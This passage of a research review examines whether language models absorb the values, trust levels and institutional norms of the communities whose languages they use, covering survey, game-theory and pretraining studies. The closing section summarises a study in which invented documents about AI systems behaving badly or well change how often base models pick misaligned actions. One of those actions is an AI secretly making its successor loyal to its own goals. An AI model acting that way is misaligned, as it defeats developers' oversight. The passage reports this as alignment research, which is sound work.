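Powdthavee removed Chinese because of two pairs of languages. Danish and Chinese were far apart on institutions but had almost identical ratings, while Chinese and Hindi were close on institutions but had very different ratings. Powdthavee attributes the similar ratings of Danish and Chinese to post-training, which supposedly pulls answers in Chinese towards Western views. In support, Powdthavee cites *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared Chinese and American models with survey answers from people in both countries.

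Powdthavee attributes the difference between Chinese and Hindi to political moderation in DeepSeek. According to Powdthavee, moderation lowers the model's ratings in Chinese so that they resemble the Hindi ones, which increases the difference between the two languages. Pan and Xu asked models 145 political questions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They found that models from China refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, with smaller differences on less sensitive questions.

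This cannot be right as stated, because similar ratings have a smaller difference. The direction is also wrong, because DeepSeek was stricter than Western models about institutional stories in Chinese, while Hindi ratings were the most permissive. DeepSeek's strictness could have moved the Chinese average away from Hindi and towards Danish, which would explain both odd pairs.

But that effect is probably too small. In Study 1, DeepSeek's average rating for institutional stories in Chinese was 2.36, compared with 2.84 for four Western models, a gap of 0.48. In English the gap was 0.23, so about 0.25 was specific to Chinese. DeepSeek is one of six models, so this would lower the Chinese average by only about 0.04, while the typical spread between languages was around 0.18.

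Post-training may be the better explanation, but then it should apply to other languages too. All six models learned mostly from English. If their developers' preferences override Chinese experience, Powdthavee needs to explain why they don't override Thai or Bengali experience. One plausible reason is that developers do more post-training in Chinese than in Bengali. In that case, the amount of post-training could also explain the differences between the other languages.

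### Other causes of the same pattern

If models apply what they learned in post-training most consistently in English, similar languages and languages with many wealthy customers, they would give strict answers about bribery in Danish and Japanese and more lenient ones in Bengali, regardless of what people write in Bengali. Because rich countries tend to have less corruption, this pattern would look like an effect of people's experience with institutions. General weakness in a language would probably also affect answers to the control stories, but the differences in those answers did not track institutions. Post-training that specifically targets crime and corruption could still produce the pattern.

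Governments also influence the text that models are trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open model more positive about China's leaders and political institutions. Commercial models also answered questions about these leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. So Chinese text affects models' answers about Chinese institutions, but at least part of the effect comes from what the state publishes, which can contradict what citizens experience. Press freedom is one of the three parts of Powdthavee's institutional distance, so a correlation with that distance could partly reflect censorship.

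A model can also infer from a question in Danish that the user probably lives in Denmark, and models have learned a good deal about Danish institutions from text in every language. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) asked models to rate 171 countries on 54 political indicators from V-Dem, a project that collects such ratings from experts. The models' ratings matched the experts' well. But *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated the test with newer models, found that all of them did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. Some of these models may have memorized the published ratings, and all of them seem to lag behind events.

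Naming the country in a prompt is also enough to recover some information about trust. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used English prompts to have two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as residents of 30 countries. When the prompts gave only age and gender, the typical correlation between the models' country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. With fuller descriptions of the respondents, correlations for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system were near 0.80.

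Wang suggests that models recover what people publicly say about a country, which would explain why the models did badly on private matters such as feeling safe after dark. The models were also no substitute for other surveys, since averaging the answers from a country's neighbours ranked countries about as well and estimated their levels much more accurately. Still, if a model can recover trust in the police from an English prompt with the word "Finland", it might do the same from a Finnish prompt without the Finnish language adding anything.

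### A design that would separate them

The most useful comparison would be between countries that share a language but have different institutions, such as Portugal, Brazil and Angola. Researchers could write each story in all three countries' varieties of Portuguese without naming a country. Differences in the model's responses would then be hard to attribute to Portuguese as a whole, or to how much post-training the model received in Portuguese. They could also name the country and keep the variety constant, to measure how much of the difference comes from the model's knowledge of the country.

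Existing results suggest that current models would do poorly on this test. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of norms with surveys from many societies. Models underestimated how much societies differ, and prompting them in local languages reduced this underestimate by 22% to 69%, depending on the model. But for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which are both Arabic-speaking, the models' estimated differences were almost unrelated to the surveyed ones, whether the prompts were in English or Arabic. The gain from local languages may therefore come more from distinguishing languages than from distinguishing the communities that use them.

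Testing base models would provide another check. If post-training hides institutional experience, the differences between languages should be larger in base models and should track institutions more closely. If post-training creates the differences, they should be smaller in base models. Several people should also translate each story independently, so that researchers can estimate how much the wording alone matters.

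Most importantly, native speakers should rate the same stories. Powdthavee compared models' ratings of how acceptable a bribe is with indices of how institutions perform, but such ratings concern injunctive norms, or what people approve of, and people who live with corruption may condemn it more strongly than anyone. Human ratings would show whether the models reflect speakers' views at all. Researchers would also need more languages, about 29 independent ones for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a language's average rating and its country's corruption score. No other team appears to have repeated Powdthavee's experiment.

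### Cooperation in different languages

Researchers can use games to study models' choices instead of their stated judgements. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If a language reflects how much its speakers trust one another, models should cooperate more in the languages of trusting communities, and different models should roughly agree on which languages produce more cooperation.

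In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 games of ten rounds in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. An earlier study, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), let players exchange messages and found a similar inconsistency. Messages in Arabic made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative, while messages in any of the three languages tested made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative.

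The prompts in different languages were not equivalent either. The game expresses outcomes as penalties, but the Chinese and Arabic versions told the players to maximize their reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the languages as five different prompts and do not claim to have found a cultural effect.

Their main experiment also suggests that a model may not have a stable level of cooperation to compare. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the game's incentives unchanged, like switching from dollars to cents. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another. Gemini cooperated more than Claude, GPT and Qwen at every scale, but Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at some scales and the most cooperative at others. The effect of scale also differed between languages, so a ranking of languages could depend on the scale too.

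*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested LLM agents in a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. Cooperation often collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. But this compares only two languages, so any difference between their prompts, training texts or communities could explain the result.

### What models expect of other people

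In the *trust game*, one player receives $10 and chooses how much of it to send to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player's choice depends partly on how trustworthy they expect the second to be, so the game is a behavioural counterpart to survey questions about trust.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation in 20 models. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share of the money the next player would return. From its answer, they generated five new exchanges, showed those to the model and asked again. After about 20 rounds, the answers no longer depended on the starting examples and so reflected the model's own expectation.

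In experiments with people, players return 37% of the money on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human results, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. But the human figures pool many experiments, and Yan and colleagues did not compare countries or languages, so GPT-4.1's close match is not evidence that it has learned how trustworthy any particular community is. The models presumably learned from much of the same web text, so the differences between them suggest that developers' choices matter. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) also found sharp differences between models, but used only English.

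One-shot games may also make the models seem more like people than they are. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), three models sent about as much as people did in a single round, but they repaid trust differently from people when the game continued.

Unlike these studies, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) changed the models' training text, using copies of Qwen3-32B trained on different sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads. All the sets described people doing the same tasks with AI chatbots, but one portrayed users as mostly wanting to help others and another portrayed them as mostly wanting to exploit others.

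The model trained on documents about exploitative users predicted lower returns in the trust game and sent less money to strangers. It also scored lower on a questionnaire about generalized trust, although the documents described only chatbot users. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, it sent that player $0.08 on average, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide the return. The training had evidently reduced its trust in people, not just its willingness to risk money.

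This is strong evidence that models can learn from descriptions of how people behave and act on them, but some results fit less neatly. When given no record of the other player, both trained versions of Qwen sent more than the original model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the version trained on text about exploitative users again sent less, but it predicted slightly more back.

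The documents also stated people's motives outright, as established findings or background assumptions. A community's ordinary writing seldom does that, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn the same expectations from stories about permits and traffic stops. The descriptions did not have to be accurate to have an effect. Kumar and colleagues invented both kinds of user, and the models still learned to trust or distrust people based on those descriptions.

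## Norms and values: language models given value surveys

The version of Qwen trained on documents about exploitative users expected little of other people, but this doesn't show that it approved of exploitation. Knowing a community's views doesn't require sharing them. A historian can describe medieval objections to lending at interest without holding them, and a model might similarly predict what Jordanians would say about divorce but give a quite different answer itself.

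Studies often don't separate what a model has learned about a community's values from the model's own default values, because both are measured by giving the model the World Values Survey and comparing its answers with people's. Asking "How would someone from Jordan answer?" tests what the model has learned about Jordan, while asking only the survey question reveals its default values.

### What models know about communities

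Early work with multilingual models changed only the language of the questions. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2023) turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word and had three models complete them in 13 languages. The completions varied between languages, but the variation matched the survey results only weakly. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl and colleagues, 2023) compared models' moral judgements in five languages, including Arabic, Czech and Chinese. These judgements also varied between languages, but the differences did not necessarily match those in human opinion.

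Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models*, tested English-language models by naming a country in an English prompt. The models estimated the norms of individual countries less accurately than they estimated the moral judgements of English speakers. Further training on survey answers improved the estimates for other countries but worsened those for English speakers.

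More recent models contain more information about a country's values, but how much of it appears in their answers depends on the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four large models. They covered 13 countries in seven languages and used four kinds of prompt. The first was only the question in the local language. The second added that the user came from the country, the third added an instruction to answer as if the model came from there, and the fourth added a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

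The researchers measured the distance between a model's answer and the survey's on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with asking the bare question in English. Negative numbers mean that the answers moved further from the survey:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
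| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role play. But it reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's slightly larger gain is less certain because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

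The distance could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave a single answer while people disagree. If half of a country's respondents choose the second of four ordered options and half choose the third, either answer is 0.17 away from the survey. The remaining distance therefore overstates how inaccurate the models are, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The hardest topics and countries

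All four models did best on religion, as word embeddings trained on tweets had. They did worst on trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, accountability for corruption and some questions about what is essential to democracy. On questions about institutions and democracy, Qwen's predictions were slightly further from the survey than its plain English answers were. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models pick up widely discussed differences, such as how religious a country is, more easily than details about how people regard their institutions.

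This seems to conflict with the finding that two small models could rank European countries quite well by trust in the police, parliament and courts. But in Europe, trust in institutions tends to be higher where governments are richer and less corrupt, so a model could do well there with that rule alone. The rule fails for China, where survey respondents report very high trust. GPT-5.4 missed this, and it also greatly overestimated trust in India, which the rule would not explain. Some Chinese respondents may overstate their trust out of caution, so part of the error may be in the survey.

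The country results can seem contradictory because one study reports gains and the other reports accuracy. Wedgwood and colleagues found the smallest gains for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, while Jordan had the largest gains in three of the four models. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that models were least accurate for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, and more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe.

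Jian and colleagues tested nine older open models on 160 questions, had them answer as residents of 59 countries, and scored how closely the answers matched the survey. Wedgwood and colleagues instead measured how much closer the answers came when the prompt named the country. Naming Britain can improve a model's answers only slightly if its default answers already resemble British ones. If the defaults are far from Jordanian opinion, even a rough idea of Jordan can improve the answers a lot and still leave them quite inaccurate.

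Jian and colleagues avoided the problem of single answers by using the probability that a model gave to each option. They compared these probabilities with the survey percentages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and defined accuracy as one minus the divergence. Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across models. In the most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across countries was only about 0.036, so the inequality between countries is systematic but not enormous.

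Accuracy tended to be higher for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. These countries probably produce more of the text that models are trained on, which may explain the higher accuracy. But a model could also score well for a country it had no information about, if its default answers happened to match those of people there. High accuracy for Australia may therefore reflect a model's default values more than the information it has about Australia.

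There is some evidence that language models' predictions can miss differences between countries. About 60% of Americans and more than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraq were closer to American answers than to Iraqi ones. A useful check would be to score each model's default answers against every country's answers and report how much its predictions improve on those defaults, as Wedgwood and colleagues did.

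Models' accuracy varies between countries at least partly because they lack information. When Jian and colleagues gave models the same group's survey results for three other questions, this variation usually shrank, and in GLM-4-9B it fell by almost half. Such results are only available where someone has already done a survey, so this method can't replace surveys.

### Whose answers the defaults resemble

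The best-known study of default values is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), by Tao, Viberg and colleagues. They gave five GPT models the ten questions used to make the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, about subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people. The map combines the answers into two scores. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

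All five models' default answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When Tao and colleagues told the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. The models therefore contained some information about values that differed from their defaults.

On a map like this, every model has a nearest country, even if it resembles none of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security, achievement and power. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The models' average answers accounted for about 92% of the squared distance.

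The two results are compatible, because points that are close on a two-dimensional map can be far apart in ten dimensions. GPT models' answers might resemble those of Protestant Europe more than those of any other group of countries and still not resemble them closely.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* also reports that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than any national group. Querying a model repeatedly is more like interviewing one person repeatedly than surveying a nation, so we would expect the answers to vary less. The result matters mainly to researchers who want to use one model's repeated answers in place of a sample of people.

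Asking a model to answer as someone in a particular occupation shifts its answers, but usually not to another part of the cultural map. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer as people in 234 occupations, such as accountant and nurse. Roles in finance and security moved the answers towards secular values, and religious occupations moved them towards traditional ones, but the answers for most groups of occupations stayed in a broadly Western area.

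### Whether language skill brings speakers' values

If models absorb people's values along with their language, a model that is good at Chinese should answer more like Chinese people when prompted in Chinese. *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reports such a shift in psychological tests given in Chinese and English to GPT and Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In Chinese, the models put more weight on relationships with others and less on the independent individual. They also reasoned more holistically, paying more attention to context than to the separate properties of things. Both differences match those cultural psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people.

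The shift also affected advice. When the researchers used Chinese, GPT was more likely to recommend advertising slogans that appealed to relationships. However, two languages are too few to establish a general rule. As in the experiment on corruption in nine languages, a model could also be inferring the user's country from the language.

Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that such shifts are not reliable. Switching from English to the local language changed the models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on the study's scale, depending on the model. But the answers of three of the four models moved slightly further from those of the language's speakers, while Gemini's moved slightly closer (first column of the table).

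Jian and colleagues obtained better results by asking in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, although some models became less accurate. When Qwen2.5-72B was asked to choose between freedom and security as a Jordanian, it gave freedom a probability of 100% in English and security a probability of 79% in Arabic. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security.

These prompts also named the country and gave the model a role. The local language may therefore have helped the model use its information about Jordan without changing its values. Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts in the first column specified neither a country nor a role, so they tested the model's default answers, and the local language hardly helped.

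A more direct test is whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared successive models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Better language skills went with a closer match in Google's Gemma models but not in OpenAI's. How consistently a model answered predicted the match better than its skill in the language did.

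Additional training in a language has small effects. Jian and colleagues tested versions of Llama-2 given extra training on text in six languages. Accuracy rose on average in all six, but the Arabic version became about 3.4% more accurate for Morocco and 1.2% less accurate for Jordan. One body of Arabic text can't represent both countries equally well if their people hold different views. Models built for one language have no clear advantage either. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict survey answers in three Arab countries, the predictions of Jais, an Arabic model, moved further from the actual answers, while those of all four larger models moved closer.

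### How values relate, and who holds them

Text contains good information about which values go together. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, studied a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, which measures 19 kinds of value with three items each. Each item describes a person who considers something important, such as having a good time or living in a secure country, and respondents say how similar they are to that person.

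In human answers, some values conflict. People who care a lot about power, for example, tend to care less about protecting nature. Pellert and colleagues tried to recover these relationships from the wording of the items alone. They used a language model to turn each item into a vector, as word embeddings do for words. The raw vectors were all fairly similar, because the items share a style and a sentence structure, so conflicts did not show up as negative correlations. The researchers removed the shared part by subtracting the average vector of the whole questionnaire:

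adjusted vector = item's vector − average of all 57 vectors

They then calculated the correlation between each pair of the 19 values and compared the 171 results with those from people in 49 countries. The two sets had a correlation of 0.74, so the text explained 55% of the variation in the human results. On a two-dimensional plot, the values formed a circle much like the one Schwartz's theory predicts, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

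The 55% comes from the best of five embedding models. Some of it reflects definitions, since the theory treats concern for nature and concern for other people as parts of universalism, and their items have related meanings. The questionnaire is also available online, so the model may have seen it during training, along with discussions of the theory. Still, the researchers didn't tell the model which items belonged together, and the result fits earlier findings. The vectors in Gemma also reproduced the relationships between rating scales better than the ratings of individual words.

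None of this shows who holds which values. Suppose that everyone in one country rates tradition two points higher than people in another country do, and that the countries are otherwise identical. The averages differ greatly, but the correlations between values are exactly the same, because adding a constant to everyone's rating doesn't change a correlation:

corr(x + 2, y) = corr(x, y)

A perfect record of how values relate would therefore fit both countries equally well. The human correlations in this study were also pooled over all 49 countries, so the comparison could not show differences between them. To find out which country values tradition more, a researcher needs text from or about each country and some way to check the estimate.

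### Noise from seeds and wording

All conclusions about a model's default values depend on it answering roughly the same way when someone repeats or rephrases a question. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested this by comparing twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on the ten questions Tao and colleagues had used.

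To measure random variation, they asked each model the same question ten times with different seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 introductions with the same basic meaning. These told the model to answer as, for instance, "an average human being" or "a typical person", in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The *noise-to-signal ratio* compares both kinds of variation with the differences between models:

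NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of a model's answers across seeds and across wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. Suppose a model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. If its answers vary by 0.5 across seeds and 1.9 across wordings, and the models' averages vary by 2.0, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.9) / 2.0 = 1.2. A single answer is too noisy to tell reliably whether this model is more permissive than the typical model.

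The ratio of noise to the differences between models was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), and above 2 in 14. It was highest for questions about abortion and about whether people put economic security ahead of freedom and participation. The median ratio was 0.96 for the question of whether most people can be trusted, so noise was about as large as the differences between models. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

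Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low median ratio, but 25 of 29 rewordings of the question on homosexuality changed its answer. Claude's ratios are underestimates, because the researchers could not vary its seed and recorded that source of noise as zero.

Refusals kept Nguyen and Ahmad from placing two models on the map. Llama 3.1 did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, did not answer the question about national pride. Treating a refusal as a perfectly stable answer would have made these models look more reliable than they are. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also backfire. Asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is raised that question's median ratio from 0.95 to 1.45.

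### Which findings survive

Nguyen and Ahmad found the same general lean, with all ten models they could place, including four from Chinese developers, in the self-expressive half of the map. The models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. But this does not establish that models have the values of Protestant Europeans, because they ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the other axis. Two small Qwen models were so secular that they lay above the top of the published map.

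A high ratio does not undermine the general lean, because the denominator is the variation between models, not between countries. If twelve models gave nearly the same answer and all were far from Egypt's, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio very high. Researchers could not rank the models, but they could still be confident that none answered like the average Egyptian. To test whether a model resembles a country, researchers should compare the noise with the distance between the two.

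The ratio also describes single answers. Averaging over 30 wordings would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 5.5 (√30), so a study that uses many prompts can be more precise than the ratio suggests. But averaging doesn't remove effects that all the models share. Both the friendly and the combative tone tended to move models towards self-expression and secular values, so the average position depends on how many prompts of each kind a researcher includes.

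Reading a model's exact coordinates as its culture is not justified, at least when a study has used one prompt and reported no measure of error. Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training data explains the lean, because neither the Chinese models nor AceGPT moved clearly towards the countries they were built for. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since all the questions were in English, AceGPT refused some of them, and a model from a Chinese company may still have learned from a lot of English text.

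Comparisons between models may be more stable than their exact positions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or freedom-loving. The models' apparent values depended strongly on the task. They chose the more secular or freedom-loving option 80% of the time when judging someone's behaviour, but only 57% when acting on a user's behalf.

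Despite these shifts, the models' rankings stayed more similar than chance would predict. Between Russian and English versions of the same scenarios, the rank correlations were 0.90 for obedience versus freedom and 0.79 for religion versus secularism. Between roles, the correlations were lower, at 0.65 and 0.35. Models at the extremes tended to stay there, while those in the middle often changed places.

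A flaw in the design could make the order look more stable than it is. The secular or freedom-loving option came second in over 90% of the scenarios where its position could be identified automatically, and the researchers did not swap the options in the main test. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore look consistently freedom-loving in every role and language. A small pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but its details are missing.

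Stable answers can also be meaningless. Qwen2.5-3B hardly changed its answers, yet it had the most secular position of any model, far from the countries its developers know best. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues, which used statements with opposite meanings. People who agree that they are tidy usually disagree that they are messy, so their scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In models the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, because the models tended to agree, or disagree, with both kinds.

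A habit like this could explain some of the distance between models and countries in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. That study asked each model 150,000 times, but repetition removes random noise, not a consistent way of using the answer scale. Questionnaire answers may also have little to do with what a model does. In another study cited by Didenko and colleagues, the ranking of values in a model's questionnaire answers was almost unrelated to the ranking in its responses to open-ended situations (median correlation 0.04).

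### Better averages with less disagreement

Developers who want a model to represent a country often train it further on survey answers from that country. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Aligned but Flattened*, training six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries and testing them on other respondents. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

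The trained models matched the respondents better than the original models did, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But their answers varied much less between people from different countries. The researchers' diversity score, which measures how much answers differ between two such people, was 37.9 for the human respondents, between 17.5 and 31.2 for the original models, and below 11 after training.

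That score compares people across countries, so it does not directly show a loss of diversity within any one country, but another of the study's measures does, at least indirectly. Human respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 for the original models and 1.1 to 1.7 for the trained ones. A model that gives almost the same answer for everybody cannot reproduce disagreements among Nigerians or among Russians.

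The way researchers score a match encourages this. Suppose that 60% of a country's people would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and that nothing in the prompt reveals who belongs to which group. A model that always answers yes is right 60% of the time. One that reproduces the real division, by answering yes at random in 60% of cases, is right only 52% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

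A model gets a better score if it leaves out minority answers. After training, all six models chose the most common human answer more often than before, and most of them chose it more often than the human respondents did.

This does not explain every case. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much", losing the diversity of the human answers. The researchers suggest that this is a safe choice because it lies between other popular answers. But under their own scoring method, it earns only 0.74 on this question, while the best single answer, "somewhat", would have earned 0.79.

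The experiment covers one training method, small models and few respondents, so flattening may not be inevitable. Training a model to match the percentages for each group, instead of one person's answer at a time, would at least stop rewarding it for ignoring minority answers. Researchers would also need to report how well the model reproduces the spread of answers within each country, because that can get worse while the average match improves.

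## What pretraining puts in and what later training changes

Developers who train a model on survey answers from Nigeria or Russia choose the values they want it to express. The origin of most chatbots' default values is less obvious. They could come from the web pages used in pretraining, the example conversations used in post-training, or both.

Values that come from web pages are a particular concern because developers may release a model without noticing them. A disposition is a *silent import* if it traces to pretraining text, nobody chose it, and it survives into the released model. If a chatbot tends to excuse small payments to officials, for example, the leniency could be a silent import, or it could come from a few careless examples in post-training. To establish silent import, researchers would need to pretrain a second copy of the model on the same text minus the forum posts that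 excuse such payments, give both copies the same post-training, and find that the second copy is stricter. They would also need to check that the developers had not wanted the leniency.

### Partisan text and media diets

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so early experiments continued training a finished model on chosen texts. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, using news articles and Reddit posts from the left, centre and right of American politics. They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, but most of the shifts were small. The test compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any model's answers matched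 the opinions of the people who wrote the text.

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of language models with answers to a national election survey. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans, and had both continue sentences about public figures and social groups. The continuations matched the two parties' survey answers much better than several baseline methods did.

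In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted models to online news, television and radio. The models' answers helped predict how people who used those media responded to polls about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. Predictions were better for people who followed the news closely, as we would expect if the models had picked up what those people read and heard.

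In all three experiments, changing the text changed the opinions, which meets the first condition for silent import. None tested the third condition, because these models never went through post-training.

### Models that learned only from old text

The values of the past differ from today's more than those of two American parties differ from each other, but what a modern model learned from modern text is hard to suppress.

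*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a contemporary model's output didn't match the style of period prose even when the model was given examples. After further training on period text, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic writing. The paper tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text.

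Several groups have now trained language models on historical text. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. About 98% of that text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, so the model mostly represents people who published books that a university library kept.

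A strict cutoff is hard to enforce. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue entries and other modern additions from the scanned pages, then measured how well their model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well, while the date made little difference for an ordinary Llama model. Talkie's cutoff is less secure, since it can correctly name the US president of 1936.

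Post-training can also introduce modern influences, because the example conversations usually come from living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues therefore took their example answers from old documents. Every word in an answer had to appear in the source passage, except for a short list of function words. However, a modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for anachronisms.

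Models pretrained only on historical text could show which values a model absorbs from a society unlike our own, but most tests so far don't measure values. TypewriterLM's tests measure knowledge and language skills. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses historical texts to test how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write the answers themselves. The answer key consists of texts, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether those texts reflected what most people thought.

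Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied values more directly in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned old survey questions, including one from 1936 about married women earning money, into sentences for Talkie or GPT-5.5 to complete with a moral verdict and a reason. Each of the 240 participants talked to one of the models and tried to predict its verdicts. Beforehand, participants tended to think that people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Those who talked to Talkie no longer thought so on average, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 hardly changed their view. The groups differed by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.56).

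That effect size describes the participants and, as Yakura and colleagues warn, is not evidence that Talkie's verdicts match those of people in 1930. They also note that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff, so Talkie's style or limited ability could have contributed to the effect.

### Text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on what models learn from descriptions of AI. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents about AI, roughly 9% of the data, with other web text. They trained two more on ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly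 for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad, or *misaligned*, action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second:

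| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a weak preference for the good action. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI.

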